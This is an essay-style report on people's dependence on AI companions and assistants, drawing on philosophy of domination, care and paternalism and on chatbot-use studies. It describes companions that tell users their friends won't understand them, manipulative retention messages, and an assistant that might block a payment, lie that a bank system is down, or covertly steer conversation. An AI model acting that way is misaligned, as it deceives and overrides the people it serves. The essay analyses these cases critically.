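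Goodin defended the welfare state against politicians who wanted people to rely on themselves. He thought dependence was a problem because it exposes people to exploitation, and that welfare rights reduce this exposure by taking away providers' discretion over whether to help (Cockburn 2021, *Varieties of economic dependence*). *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State* (Goodin 1985) observed that "self-reliance" in practice meant reliance on families. A son can decide not to help this month, while an official who administers a legal entitlement need not have that choice. Goodin therefore found heavy reliance on families more objectionable than equally heavy reliance on the state.

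A companion app clearly meets the condition of unequal power, but whether it supplies something its user needs depends on the user. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, cites earlier research as evidence that AI companionship can supplement human support and give people a low-pressure place to explore social life. People with friends could do without this, even if they enjoy it. Xu and colleagues cite research in which companion systems eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to, and those students plainly needed something the app gave them.

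A user who has become attached to a companion depends on the one company that can supply it, with its memory of the past year. Replika has several rivals, including Character.AI, Nomi, CHAI and Talkie, but none of them can supply a user's Replika companion. Some companions also disparage the human alternatives. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described companions that claimed to be the only ones who could truly understand the user, and said that family or friends wouldn't understand or didn't deserve the user's confidences. A user who believes this has fewer people to turn to, even if family and friends are still willing to help.

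Providers have wide discretion. Lange describes how Character.AI tightened its content filters in 2023 and 2024 without notice, so that characters people had talked to for months became evasive or refused subjects they used to discuss. The company may have had good reasons, but it still had discretion over its users because they had no part in the decision. According to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, providers' control can turn an emotional dependence into a technical and economic one through subscriptions, memory limits, interruptions and model changes.

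So the same app can be harmless to Daniel in his first month and leave him open to exploitation a year later, because by then he needs it and has no alternative. A brief dependence can also meet Goodin's conditions. 4TU.Ethics' *Who cares!?* describes an imagined tourist who drains her phone looking for another route to the airport after all the trains stop, then turns to Uber. The essay repeats an accusation, which Uber has denied, that the company charges more when a rider's battery is low. A company that did this would be exploiting a dependence that had begun only an hour earlier.

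Being able to exploit someone is different from doing it. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson, who understands exploitation as taking unfair advantage, objects that Goodin's account doesn't adequately explain what makes it unfair. Daniel's provider could meet all four conditions and still charge a modest price, keep the companion's character steady and never mislead him. Some philosophers think Daniel would still have a complaint.

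### The kindly master

They belong to the republican tradition, named after the Roman republic. Its standard example is a slave with a gentle master who lets him do as he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he isn't free, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. The master's kindness affects how often he interferes, but he can still do so at will.

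Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, reaches this conclusion in stages:

1. Suppose freedom meant only that nothing blocks the option a person prefers. A prisoner could then set himself free by learning to like prison, which is absurd.
2. Freedom therefore requires the other options to be open as well. Isaiah Berlin, who made this point, pictured a free choice as a set of open doors.
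3. But imagine a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will and happens to leave them all open. The person walks through whichever door they like, but only because the doorkeeper allows it.
4. The doorkeeper therefore controls the choice without doing anything, and a free choice requires that there be no such doorkeeper.

People who live under such control often adjust to it. Hamilton mentions a wife or husband who heaps praise on a bad-tempered partner to avoid an outburst. An observer counting acts of interference might therefore find none.

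Other philosophers define freedom as the absence of interference and resist the conclusion that the slave of a kind master is unfree. They can ask what the slave is missing if the master is so reliably kind that interference is almost impossible. The disagreement is about whether freedom depends on what is likely to happen or on who decides. The republican answer, that it depends on who decides, is convincing for the slave, because the master controls the slave's whole life. It matters less where the power is small, and Pettit's definition allows for this because it treats domination as a matter of degree and applies it only to certain choices.

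A provider that withdraws a companion app doesn't dominate users who can easily replace it, just as a grocer who closes his shop doesn't dominate customers who can walk to another. That reasoning doesn't apply to users who have nowhere else to go. Pettit also holds that someone can hinder a choice by misrepresenting an option, as well as by removing or penalizing it. By that standard, a companion that told Daniel his friends would never understand him would be interfering with his choice to ring them.

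Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will, and that they could even reduce domination by removing the effects of an official's mood or pride. Ruth might benefit in this way, since her reminders arrive even when her daughter is tired or cross. But Sparks and Jayaram add that the people who run the system must be under the equal influence of those it affects, or else it may only transmit its creators' will. Ruth has no such influence over the company that provides her assistant. If anyone dominates her, it is that company, even if the assistant is kind and the company's present managers are decent.

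### Parents and infants

Parents have nearly as much power over an infant as a master has over a slave, and hardly anyone thinks they should give it up. So either the theory of domination is wrong or infancy is an exception to it.

Gheaus (2021), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, keeps the theory but examines what makes power arbitrary. Some republicans call power arbitrary when no publicly known procedure constrains it, and others when the people under it don't control it. Neither test suits an infant, who can't follow a procedure or control anybody. Gheaus therefore calls power arbitrary when it doesn't track the interests of the person under it. Parents may put a protesting toddler to bed because the toddler needs sleep. But they dominate their child where the law lets them act against the child's interests, for example by refusing a beneficial vaccination or shutting out other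 adults who would be good for the child.

She doesn't think domination can be eliminated from child-rearing, because the authorities would have to watch families at home, which would destroy an intimacy that children need. But the authorities can reduce it by dividing parents' power with other adults. She proposes compulsory early day care and a secular form of godparenting that would give every child a lasting bond with adults besides the parents.

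Many people will find these proposals too intrusive, but one of her supporting arguments is hard to reject. Power over someone is not legitimate merely because it leaves them better off than they would be with no care. Even very bad parents serve a child better than no parents at all, and Roman fathers could have used that comparison to defend their power of life and death over their children. The same argument applies when a company defends a companion app by comparing it with loneliness.

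Care ethicists start from the relationship instead. The philosopher Annette Baier, whom Kittay quotes, criticised treating children as adults-to-be and dying people as continuing their earlier, more potent selves. She thought this pretence of equality may protect weak people but obscures how the strong ought to treat them. Kittay wants relationships of dependence to be openly unequal and full of affection, so that even unpleasant intimate tasks become occasions for trust. The legal theorist Martha Fineman, in *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (2017), calls the relationship between parent and child inherently and "even desirably" unequal, and concludes that the law must carefully define its limits.

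Both schools would restrain a parent who harms a child, but they disagree about the power the parent still has after that. A republican sees it as a drawback to be accepted, whereas a care ethicist sees it as part of a relationship worth having. The difference matters for AI because Gheaus would leave parents partly unwatched to protect their intimacy with their children, and Ruth has no such intimacy with her AI provider. Her conversations need protecting, so inspectors should examine the company's conduct without reading them.

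### Trust and discretion

Removing a carer's discretion would prevent exploitation, on Goodin's account, but it would also prevent much good care. Gopnik's home nurse, for example, used her discretion when she set the rat traps. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier treats discretion as part of trust. To trust someone is to let them look after something one cares about, with some freedom to decide how. The person who trusts accepts being vulnerable to the other's ill will because they don't expect any. Infants are an exception, since their trust is there from the start and lasts until somebody destroys it.

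Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had stayed in bed one day, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. Ruth doesn't merely rely on her daughter but trusts her, and she may come to trust the assistant too.

She also proposed a test for whether a trusting relationship is decent. A relationship fails to the extent that one party relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of that reliance. A marriage fails the test if the husband counts on his wife's ignorance of their finances. Daniel's relationship with his provider would fail if the provider kept him subscribed with messages that sounded hurt, and he would stop responding to them once he knew their purpose. It would pass if he would stay even after the provider explained exactly how it keeps him subscribed.

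Anyone who invites trust also takes on duties. Lange imagines a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's confidence and hearing about her fears and family. The adviser can't then escape his duties by saying he never formally promised anything or by pointing to a disclaimer in the contract. Lange argues that terms of service don't release a company either if it designed a companion to make people rely on it. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* quotes Goodin's more general claim that a strong party's duties to a dependent one "both precede and constrain any bargain" between them. On Goodin's view, Ruth's provider would owe her protection because she depends on it, whatever terms she accepted when she signed up.

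### Who is vulnerable to human-like AI

Regulators and designers often respond to such risks by identifying vulnerable groups. Xu and colleagues think membership in such a group should not be the only trigger for protection. In their account, everyone is vulnerable to AI that speaks and remembers like a person, because everyone needs others and responds to warmth. This vulnerability also depends on who can harm whom, and some people are far more exposed than others. They describe a user very like Ruth, who is 78, lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Rules for the old, the chronically ill and the isolated may all apply to her and conflict. A system that applies the strictest rule will restrict her most because she has the most troubles. Daniel belongs to none of the listed groups, so he would get no protection.

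One proposal is to assess the user's situation, which combines their condition, the subject of the conversation, the way the relationship is developing and the design of the product. Someone who was robust can become vulnerable within months, for example after a divorce. Xu and colleagues say that any user who invests emotionally in an AI system becomes somewhat dependent on it, as people ordinarily do when they care how someone responds. This dependence becomes dangerous when the system amplifies the attachment, with claims of special intimacy and limitless availability, until the user's other relationships lapse. The user is unlikely to report a problem, because at each step the relationship seems to be going well.

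Under this proposal, a system has to monitor what Daniel says over many conversations to detect that he is withdrawing from other people, which gives its provider more knowledge of him. Xu and colleagues would limit this by having each assessment expire when the situation that prompted it ends. They still treat group membership as a reason for extra caution, above all with children, whose expectations of relationships may be changing in ways that no single conversation reveals. But *why bioethics needs a concept* (2025) warns that wrongly classing people as especially vulnerable leads to paternalistic protection.

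The danger of dependence comes from its circumstances rather than its amount. A surgical patient under anaesthetic depends on other people for every breath, but several of them are in the room and can see what the surgeon does, the hospital must answer for the result, and a salaried surgeon gains nothing if the patient still needs her next month. Daniel depends far less on his companion, since he could live without it. Yet he has lost his other sources of company, nobody outside the provider checks how it uses its control, and the provider earns more if his need grows. Ruth is more dependent than Daniel, but she may be in less danger if her daughter also knows which tablets she takes and a pharmacist would ring if an order failed to arrive.

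## Overriding people for their own good

Ruth asks her assistant to send $30,000, most of her savings, to a man called Martin. She met him online four months ago and has never seen him. He says he is a widowed engineer on an oil rig, and that he must pay a customs bill before he can visit her. He has cancelled two video calls, and his photograph also appears on the website of a dentist in another country. The assistant can read her messages and thinks he is almost certainly a fraud. Ruth's mind is clear, and she wants to pay today. Her daughter, who knows which tablets she takes, has never heard of Martin.

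A provider that wanted to exploit Ruth would make the transfer and take a fee. A provider that cared about her would face a harder decision, because the surest way to protect her money is to use its power against her wishes.

### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically towards Y, by doing something or by omitting to do it, when three conditions hold:

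- The act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
- X does this without Y's consent.
- X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

If the assistant holds back Ruth's payment, it interferes with her liberty to spend her own money. It also acts without her consent, even if she never notices the delay, because she doesn't have to refuse something for it to be done without her consent. The second condition would fail if Ruth had agreed, when she set up the assistant, that it should hold any large payment to a stranger. The third would fail if the provider held the money only to avoid having to refund her later. Motives are often mixed, and Dworkin himself asks whether the word "only" in his definition is too strong. A sensible test for a mixed case is whether the provider would still have held the payment if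 it faced no risk of having to refund her.

People who accept some paternalism disagree about how much. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him go, even if he means to kill himself. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to keep holding him. A soft paternalist in this older sense may therefore use force, provided that its purpose is to find out whether the person is choosing knowingly. Some writers on technology instead use "soft" for gentle methods such as warnings.

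A weak paternalist interferes only when people choose means that are likely to defeat their own ends. She would restrain a man who tries to jump from a window because he thinks he will float to the ground, but not one who tries to jump because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. A strong paternalist would restrain both, because she thinks people's ends can be mistaken too.

These two distinctions can give different answers about Ruth, depending on why she wants to pay.

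| Ruth's reason | What a soft paternalist may do | What a weak paternalist may do |
|---|---|---|
| She believes Martin is who he says he is | Stop her until she has seen the evidence | Stop her, because paying won't bring him to her |
| She thinks he is probably a fraud, but will pay for the small chance that he isn't | Let her pay | Stop her, because paying will probably defeat her purpose |
| She knows he is a fraud, and wants to thank him for four months of company | Let her pay | Let her pay |

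Only someone who was both a hard and a strong paternalist would stop her in the last case.

Soft paternalism depends on knowing when a choice is informed and voluntary. Suppose the assistant shows Ruth the dentist's website, and she replies that Martin warned her people would say such things. She has the information, but four months of flattery may have left her unable to weigh it. A soft paternalist who keeps the money until Ruth agrees with the evidence has become a hard paternalist, even if they still call the delay a check.

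### By whose standards

Anyone who thinks Ruth is making a mistake needs a standard to judge her by. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe compares two patients. One is a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood products on religious grounds. A physician gives them anyway during an operation, because most people in their society think such beliefs are mistaken. The other, Mr. R., is paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident and asks to be disconnected from his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse his request because she thinks trauma has cut him off from the values he has long lived by.

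The physician is an external paternalist, who corrects a patient according to other people's values, while the intern is an internal paternalist, who corrects Mr. R. according to Mr. R.'s own values. Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify because it protects what the person really values. That can mean the values of their "true self", which are stable, deeply held and usually evident in what they said and did before. It can also mean the values of their "ideal self", which they would hold if they imagined the alternatives more fully or made their wishes more consistent.

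An internal paternalist could appeal to either Ruth's true self or her ideal self to oppose her payment. Last year she told her daughter that the savings were for staying in her own house, which is evidence about her true self. Today she wants to stay in the house and also give away the money that keeps her there. If she pictured moving out, she might see that she can't do both, and her ideal self might choose the house.

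Ben-Moshe also asks whether the person could come to accept the standard by thinking it over. The assistant would be respecting Ruth's authority over her own values if she could accept it after a calm conversation, but not if she could accept it only through some nonrational conversion, even if the assistant had identified those values correctly.

One objection is that Ruth may not care what a truer or more consistent Ruth would want. People also change. Mr. R. talked to his wife before he was paralysed, and Ruth talked to her daughter before meeting Martin. An assistant with years of Ruth's conversations has far more evidence of her values than an intern has of a patient's, but it could find an old remark to support almost any decision. It would do better to show her last year's remark and ask whether she still means it.

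### Why people object to paternalism

Mill objected to overriding people for their own good mainly because of the consequences. Adults usually know their own circumstances and wishes better than the people who would overrule them, so interference tends to do more harm than good. Some interference would help, but if nobody can reliably pick out those cases, anyone who judges rules by their results should prefer a rule against all of it. For children, Mill reversed the presumption against interference. He also thought nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because that one free choice would take away all later ones.

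Suppose a hundred women in Ruth's position ask to pay men they have never met, and ninety of the men are frauds. A system that blocks every payment protects ninety women and may wreck ten real courtships. If a better system can identify eight of the ten honest men and let those payments through, it puts only two courtships at risk, and the objection from consequences is much weaker. Mill's argument therefore gives people less protection against being overridden as AI systems become better at predicting what is good for them.

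The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is hopeful about such systems. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he proposes AI-powered "Choice Engines", which would help people overcome poor information and biases while leaving the choice to them. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger is that a Choice Engine would work as intended. If it can predict what Ruth will want next year better than she can, the old reason for leaving her alone, that she is the best judge of what she wants, no longer holds, although she remains free to ignore its advice.

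Mill had another reason, which applies however well the assistant predicts. He thought a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", even where another would be better in itself. If deciding for herself is part of what makes Ruth's life good, the assistant could be right about Martin and still take something from her by acting on that judgment. But this must be weighed against the loss of her savings. Without them she may have to leave her house, and would then have fewer decisions of her own to make.

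Other philosophers think paternalism would be objectionable even if it always worked, because it insults adults by treating them as less than equals. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, says that paternalists replace another person's judgment with their own because they think their own is better. He quotes Seana Shiffrin, who calls this an "intrusion into and insult to" a person's range of agency. On this account, the wrong is serious but not absolute, and how serious it is depends on which part of the person's reasoning the paternalist interferes with.

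In *Identity Threat*, a London School of Economics blog post, Cholbi gives the example of Ursula, who has decided to apply to Middling, and Tina, who would rather she chose Cachet. Tina could delay the application, which interferes only with Ursula's power to carry out her decision. Or she could mislead Ursula about the social life at Cachet, which interferes with Ursula's power to choose between the two. Cholbi considers an interference worse the closer it comes to what makes someone the particular person they are. This suggests that openly holding Ruth's payment may wrong her less than quietly turning her against Martin, even though only the hold stops her from paying.

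The insult also depends on who interferes, and how. Fox (2019) argues that it is milder when the interference comes from real care and concern. Ruth might forgive her daughter for hiding the bank card, but concern can't excuse interference by software that feels none. According to *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024), general laws carry less risk of stigma than one individual's judgment about another. A provider could apply the same reasoning by delaying every customer's first large payment to a stranger. The rule would apply to Daniel as well, so Ruth would have less reason to think that somebody had judged her to be a foolish old woman.

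The philosopher Jonathan Parry uses rights to explain why paternalism is wrong. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises his view that competent people have a right to control how others use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. Someone who borrows Ruth's car without asking wrongs her even if he returns it with a full tank. Someone who benefits her without properly consulting her wishes likewise interferes with something that is hers to control. In a talk at Cambridge, *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)*, Parry (2024) concluded that once a person has rejected a benefit, nobody may use that benefit to justify the act.

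So if Ruth refuses the assistant's protection, the provider can no longer cite her welfare as its reason for blocking the payment, but it can still cite other people's. Her $30,000 might pay for Martin's next ten frauds, and she has no right to control how the provider weighs those victims' welfare. Parry's account also explains why successfully protecting Ruth wouldn't justify overriding her refusal, which an argument from consequences can't do.

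*Paternalism and Exclusion* rejects the general strategy of ruling out a person's well-being as a reason for action. It is hard to believe that Ruth's welfare stops counting altogether when she says no. If a delay of one hour would save her house, most people would think that was a reason to delay, even if they also thought she had a right to complain. Because Parry's right belongs to competent people, it protects Ruth less if her memory fails, which is also when others will be most tempted to overrule her.

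### What the assistant could do about the payment

A warning is not paternalistic on most accounts. If the assistant tells Ruth about the dentist's photograph and then makes the payment, it has given her a reason and left the decision with her. But Sunstein (2014), in *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism*, argues that institutions can act paternalistically by making people choose when they would rather not. Ruth handed over her bills because she was tired of dealing with them. An assistant that made her review the evidence before every payment would override her wish to leave them to someone else.

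Refusing to help is harder to classify. A friend who won't drive someone to a casino hasn't interfered with their liberty, because that person can still take a taxi. If Ruth can telephone her bank, the assistant's refusal is like the friend's. But if the local branch has closed and she can't manage the bank's app, a refusal has the same effect as a block. An assistant can also refuse to act and still give information. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) considers AI agents with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the user's interests first. Such an agent could refuse to carry out egregious acts and still answer a question about the best vape.

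The case against refusal is stronger when the user has thought about the risk. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes a system that won't share a user's brain data with a company it distrusts, even though the user has consciously decided that the benefits are worth the risk. The paper calls this paternalism and recommends that the system warn the user or suggest a less invasive option. For Ruth, a less drastic option might be to pay nothing until Martin appears on a video call.

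Withholding information from Ruth interferes with her choice when she has a right to that information. The assistant might hide Martin's latest message, or it might keep quiet about the photograph to spare her humiliation and tell her that the bank's system is down. Telling her this is a paternalistic lie, like a doctor telling a widow that her husband died instantly when he died slowly. Coercion makes an option less attractive in a way the person can see, while a lie can make it harder to take and hide the real obstacle. If the assistant refused openly, Ruth could argue with it, but she has no reason to argue if she believes the bank's system is down.

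Steering the conversation can be hidden in the same way. Each time Ruth mentions Martin, the assistant might change the subject or bring up her late husband. It never says anything false or stops her from paying. Under Dworkin's limited test, hidden influences like these reduce a person's autonomy if she would reject them once she knew about them, and they would then stop working. Ruth would probably be furious to learn why the assistant kept mentioning her husband.

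A nudge changes how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option or adding a significant cost. Employers nudge staff when they enrol everyone in a pension and let people opt out. The assistant could schedule Ruth's payment for Thursday by default and include a button to send it now. On Dworkin's definition, many nudges aren't paternalistic, because a warning label or an easily changed default doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty. Nudges don't have to be secret either. In one study of end-of-life care, a default had just as much effect after people were told that the researchers had chosen it because defaults usually work.

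Sunstein defends nudging partly by arguing that it is inevitable, because every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, disagrees, arguing that many ways of presenting a choice produce roughly the same results, and that a presentation nobody designed to influence people isn't a nudge. He worries more about scale. A pension form nudges someone once, whereas an assistant could frame Ruth's choices about food, money and friends all day, which he calls "autocomplete for life". He would rather have AI systems ask questions that help people reach their own judgments. The evidence that nudges work is also disputed, and Koralus cites an analysis that found no evidence left after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

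Alerting Ruth's daughter doesn't stop the payment, but it takes away Ruth's control over who knows about her private life. It may also prompt someone with more influence over her than any software to interfere. If Ruth has named her daughter as the person to call about large payments, Ruth has consented to the alert. If she hasn't, the assistant has interfered with her autonomy, and she may stop confiding in it.

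Blocking the payment is the clearest interference. A soft paternalist could defend a block that ends on Thursday and comes with an explanation, but an indefinite block is hard paternalism.

### Four grounds for saying no

An assistant that refuses or blocks the payment needs a justification. Christian suggests four possible grounds for a machine to deny what its user appears to want, and develops them mainly from the way parents treat children.

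A carer might override someone because of its own preferences. A parent who doesn't want a child to be electrocuted overrides the child's wish to push metal into a socket. Christian sees a communal version of this in language models that refuse to help build a bomb, because their training reflects the preferences of a company, a state or the people who rated the models' answers. Those preferences are reason enough to refuse help with a bomb, which would hurt other people, but they are a poor reason to stop Ruth from spending her own money. A provider that blocks her payment merely because it prefers to is dominating her, and its preferences may change.

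A parent can also argue that the child will be grateful as an adult. Similarly, Ruth would probably be glad by spring that she still had her savings. But an assistant can cause the gratitude it cites. If it blocks the payment and then spends the winter persuading her that she was foolish, her thanks are weak evidence that blocking the payment was right. She might also be grateful for the lie about the bank's system, but that would not make lying to her acceptable.

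Christian's third candidate ground is that people's goals conflict, so a carer might serve the higher ones. Ruth wants to keep her house, and she wants somebody to love her. It is hard to decide which goal is higher. A system may favour the house because it can count money more easily than it can measure loneliness. Plenty of people have given up a comfortable home for someone they loved, and nobody thinks they all had their priorities wrong. This ground is most convincing when Ruth has recently ranked the goals herself and can change her mind.

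The remaining candidate is an objective idea of well-being. Christian mentions the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who showed that wanting and liking involve distinct systems in the brain, so people can be driven towards things they won't enjoy. An objective standard would protect Ruth even if she had never said anything about her savings and would never be grateful. But somebody has to set that standard, and *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing. A company that defined a good old age for millions of customers would have extraordinary influence.

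An objective standard could also justify too much interference. If the assistant may block a payment for Ruth's good, it might also be allowed to leave butter off her shopping order. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* suggests relevant differences, including how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects anyone else. Losing her savings would be sudden, severe and very likely, and at 78 she has little chance of earning them back. Butter would harm her slowly, if at all, and she can stop eating it at any time.

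Ruth's own agreement, given in advance, would be a better basis than any of the four. Dworkin describes a contractualist view on which paternalism is justified if everyone would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motivation. For example, people who know they might become depressed would probably agree to brief interventions to prevent suicide. Actual agreement is stronger evidence than a guess about what people would accept. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, takes this approach. It proposes letting users choose how much the system pushes back, see short reasons when it does, and override it. The paper accepts that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism.

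That design is vulnerable to fraud, because Martin can tell Ruth which button to press. An override that takes effect after two days would leave the decision with her and make it harder for him to rush her. She might still demand on Tuesday that the assistant ignore what she agreed to in January. Holding the money until Thursday would then go against her present wishes, but it would follow a rule she chose when nobody was pressing her for money.

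### Attentive care as an alternative

Kittay thinks overruling people and leaving them alone are not the only options, and she proposes "cooperative, respectful, attentive relations" instead. She thinks paternalism seems to be the only alternative to autonomy because people treat autonomy as the norm for every relationship.

In an interview with Potma, *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*, Kittay describes how her daughter Sesha's caregiver, Peggy, was trying to get Sesha to do the exercises her therapist had prescribed. Sesha paid no attention. Peggy eventually followed her gaze and saw that she was watching a leaf fall. For Kittay, good care starts from what the person is doing, and it is complete only when that person in some way endorses it as care. She contrasts this with "maternalism", in which the carer already knows what is good for the other person.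 Parents tell themselves that their children will thank them later, but Kittay says, "If they don't thank you later, maybe what you did wasn't care."

An attentive assistant might first ask Ruth what she likes about Martin. She might say that he asks about her day, and that she is afraid he will stop writing if she doesn't pay. The assistant could then suggest telling him that the $30,000 will take a week, to see whether he keeps writing kindly. It could also offer to go through the messages with her and her daughter, and help her find other company. Any of these might change her mind without anyone overruling her. If the assistant simply refused to help, she might buy gift cards instead and read him the codes over the phone.

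Kittay's approach would fill a gap in current systems. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to vulnerable people, argues that existing methods treat safety and autonomy as a binary choice and leave the strategies in between largely unspecified. Attentive conversation is one of those strategies and will often work better than compliance or refusal.

But Kittay's approach can't settle every case. Suppose that after a week of patient conversation Ruth still tells the assistant to send the money. Sending it would respect her autonomy, but refusing would be paternalistic, however attentive the assistant has been. The approach only makes this conflict rarer and helps the assistant understand Ruth better when it happens.

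Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, argues that the test of endorsement doesn't reliably separate good care from bad, or protect people effectively from paternalistic abuse. Martin writes to Ruth every morning and remembers her hip appointment, and she warmly endorses what he does. But it isn't care, because he does it for the money, and her endorsement can't reveal that. A paternalist can also win endorsement afterwards by persuasion, just as the assistant could produce gratitude.

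Engster prefers an objective standard of good care, which adds attentiveness, responsiveness and respect to the philosopher Stephen Darwall's theory of rational care. Martin would not meet that standard. But it also brings back the question of who decides what is good for Ruth, although a carer who has to be attentive and respectful is less likely to decide without her.

### What people accept from AI agents

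Philosophers disagree about which interference is justified, but researchers can study which kinds people tolerate. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) studied 305 participants' responses to 23 everyday scenarios in which AI assistants took varying degrees of initiative. Participants broadly accepted what Mihale-Wilson calls soft paternalism. They consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, though they didn't always see such actions as reducing their own autonomy.

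That last finding makes the results harder to interpret. If people resist an action without thinking that it reduces their autonomy, they may object for another reason, such as fear of mistakes or lack of trust. They may also fail to recognise interference when it is convenient. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* raises the related concern that people normally push back when they notice a restriction, but may not notice one imposed by AI because AI is opaque. Ruth would notice a blocked payment at once, but she might never notice that the assistant kept changing the subject.

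In *From Whether to How Much*, a related study of 272 people, Mihale-Wilson (2025) found that participants most often chose to delegate part of a task to an AI agent, rather than all of it or none. Having the assistant prepare Ruth's payments and asking her to confirm the unusual ones would fit that preference. But people's acceptance of an intervention is weak evidence that it is justified. In experiments that Dworkin describes, people on the political left and right tended to approve of a nudge when it was illustrated with an example that served their own side's aims, and to object when the example served the other side's.

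Everyday scenarios are also a poor guide to what someone would want when a stranger is asking for her life savings. Ruth's provider could ask her what she would want in that situation when she sets up the assistant, before anyone like Martin has written to her, and ask again every year or so in case her answer has changed.

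## What studies have found about people who depend on AI

What people say they would accept poorly predicts how they will fare once they rely on a system, so researchers have followed thousands of chatbot users for weeks or months. They wanted to see whether users become lonelier, spend less time with other people or find it hard to stop using the chatbot.

If heavy users of companion apps are lonelier than light users, the apps may have made them lonely, or loneliness may have led them to the apps, as it led Daniel. A randomised trial can separate these explanations because researchers assign AI use at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. A survey can show only that two things go together, even if it follows the same people for a year. But surveys can cover people who chose to use AI, and for much longer than most trials last.

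### How researchers measure emotional dependence

Most studies use questionnaires. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that used four. One measures loneliness, and another measures contact with family and friends, since a person can have plenty of company and still be lonely. The third measures emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, with questions about distress at being apart from the chatbot and the sense of needing it. The fourth measures problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms a person's health or social life.

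People may not report their feelings accurately, so some researchers also observe their behavior. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. When the study finished, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent did. Those who said goodbye averaged 66 out of 100 for sadness, compared with 36 for the rest, which suggests that the answers reflected real feelings.

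A third method is to search conversations for signs of attachment. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 automatic classifiers that look for things like pet names and requests for support. Their paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, is the companion to the MIT and OpenAI trial.

All these methods measure feelings, which are only part of asymmetric dependence. Ruth might score close to 1 for emotional dependence because she is not very fond of her assistant, even though she could not manage her tablets without it. To find out whether she could stop using it, a researcher would also have to ask who would take over from the assistant.

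### The MIT and OpenAI studies

Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Most people did little more than the minimum. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes.

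By the end of the study, participants were very slightly less lonely and socialized very slightly less with other people. We can't infer much about ChatGPT from either change, because every group used it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both.

People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, with more problematic use. The link was strongest for emotional dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. These are correlations, because participants chose how long to talk, though the finding is often quoted as evidence of harm. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, so initial loneliness alone doesn't explain the link, but it couldn't adjust for what happened to them during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second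 week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

The trial assigned voice, text and topic at random, so it could have shown their effects, but it is weak evidence that any of them makes much difference. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the voices also led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice against 4.4 by text, and adjusting for something the assignment changed can distort the comparison. Another version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

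Dropout is another problem. Phang and colleagues report that only 981 of the 2,539 people they recruited finished the study. If people who disliked the chatbot or became upset were more likely to leave, the results overrepresent the people it suited.

Phang and colleagues also ran their classifiers on more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most rarely or never showed a given sign of attachment. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the signs stayed level or became rarer for most users but became more common for a small group. The data can't show whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives caused the increase. With a pattern like this, a trial could find almost no average change even if a few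 participants became strongly attached.

### Studies that found benefits

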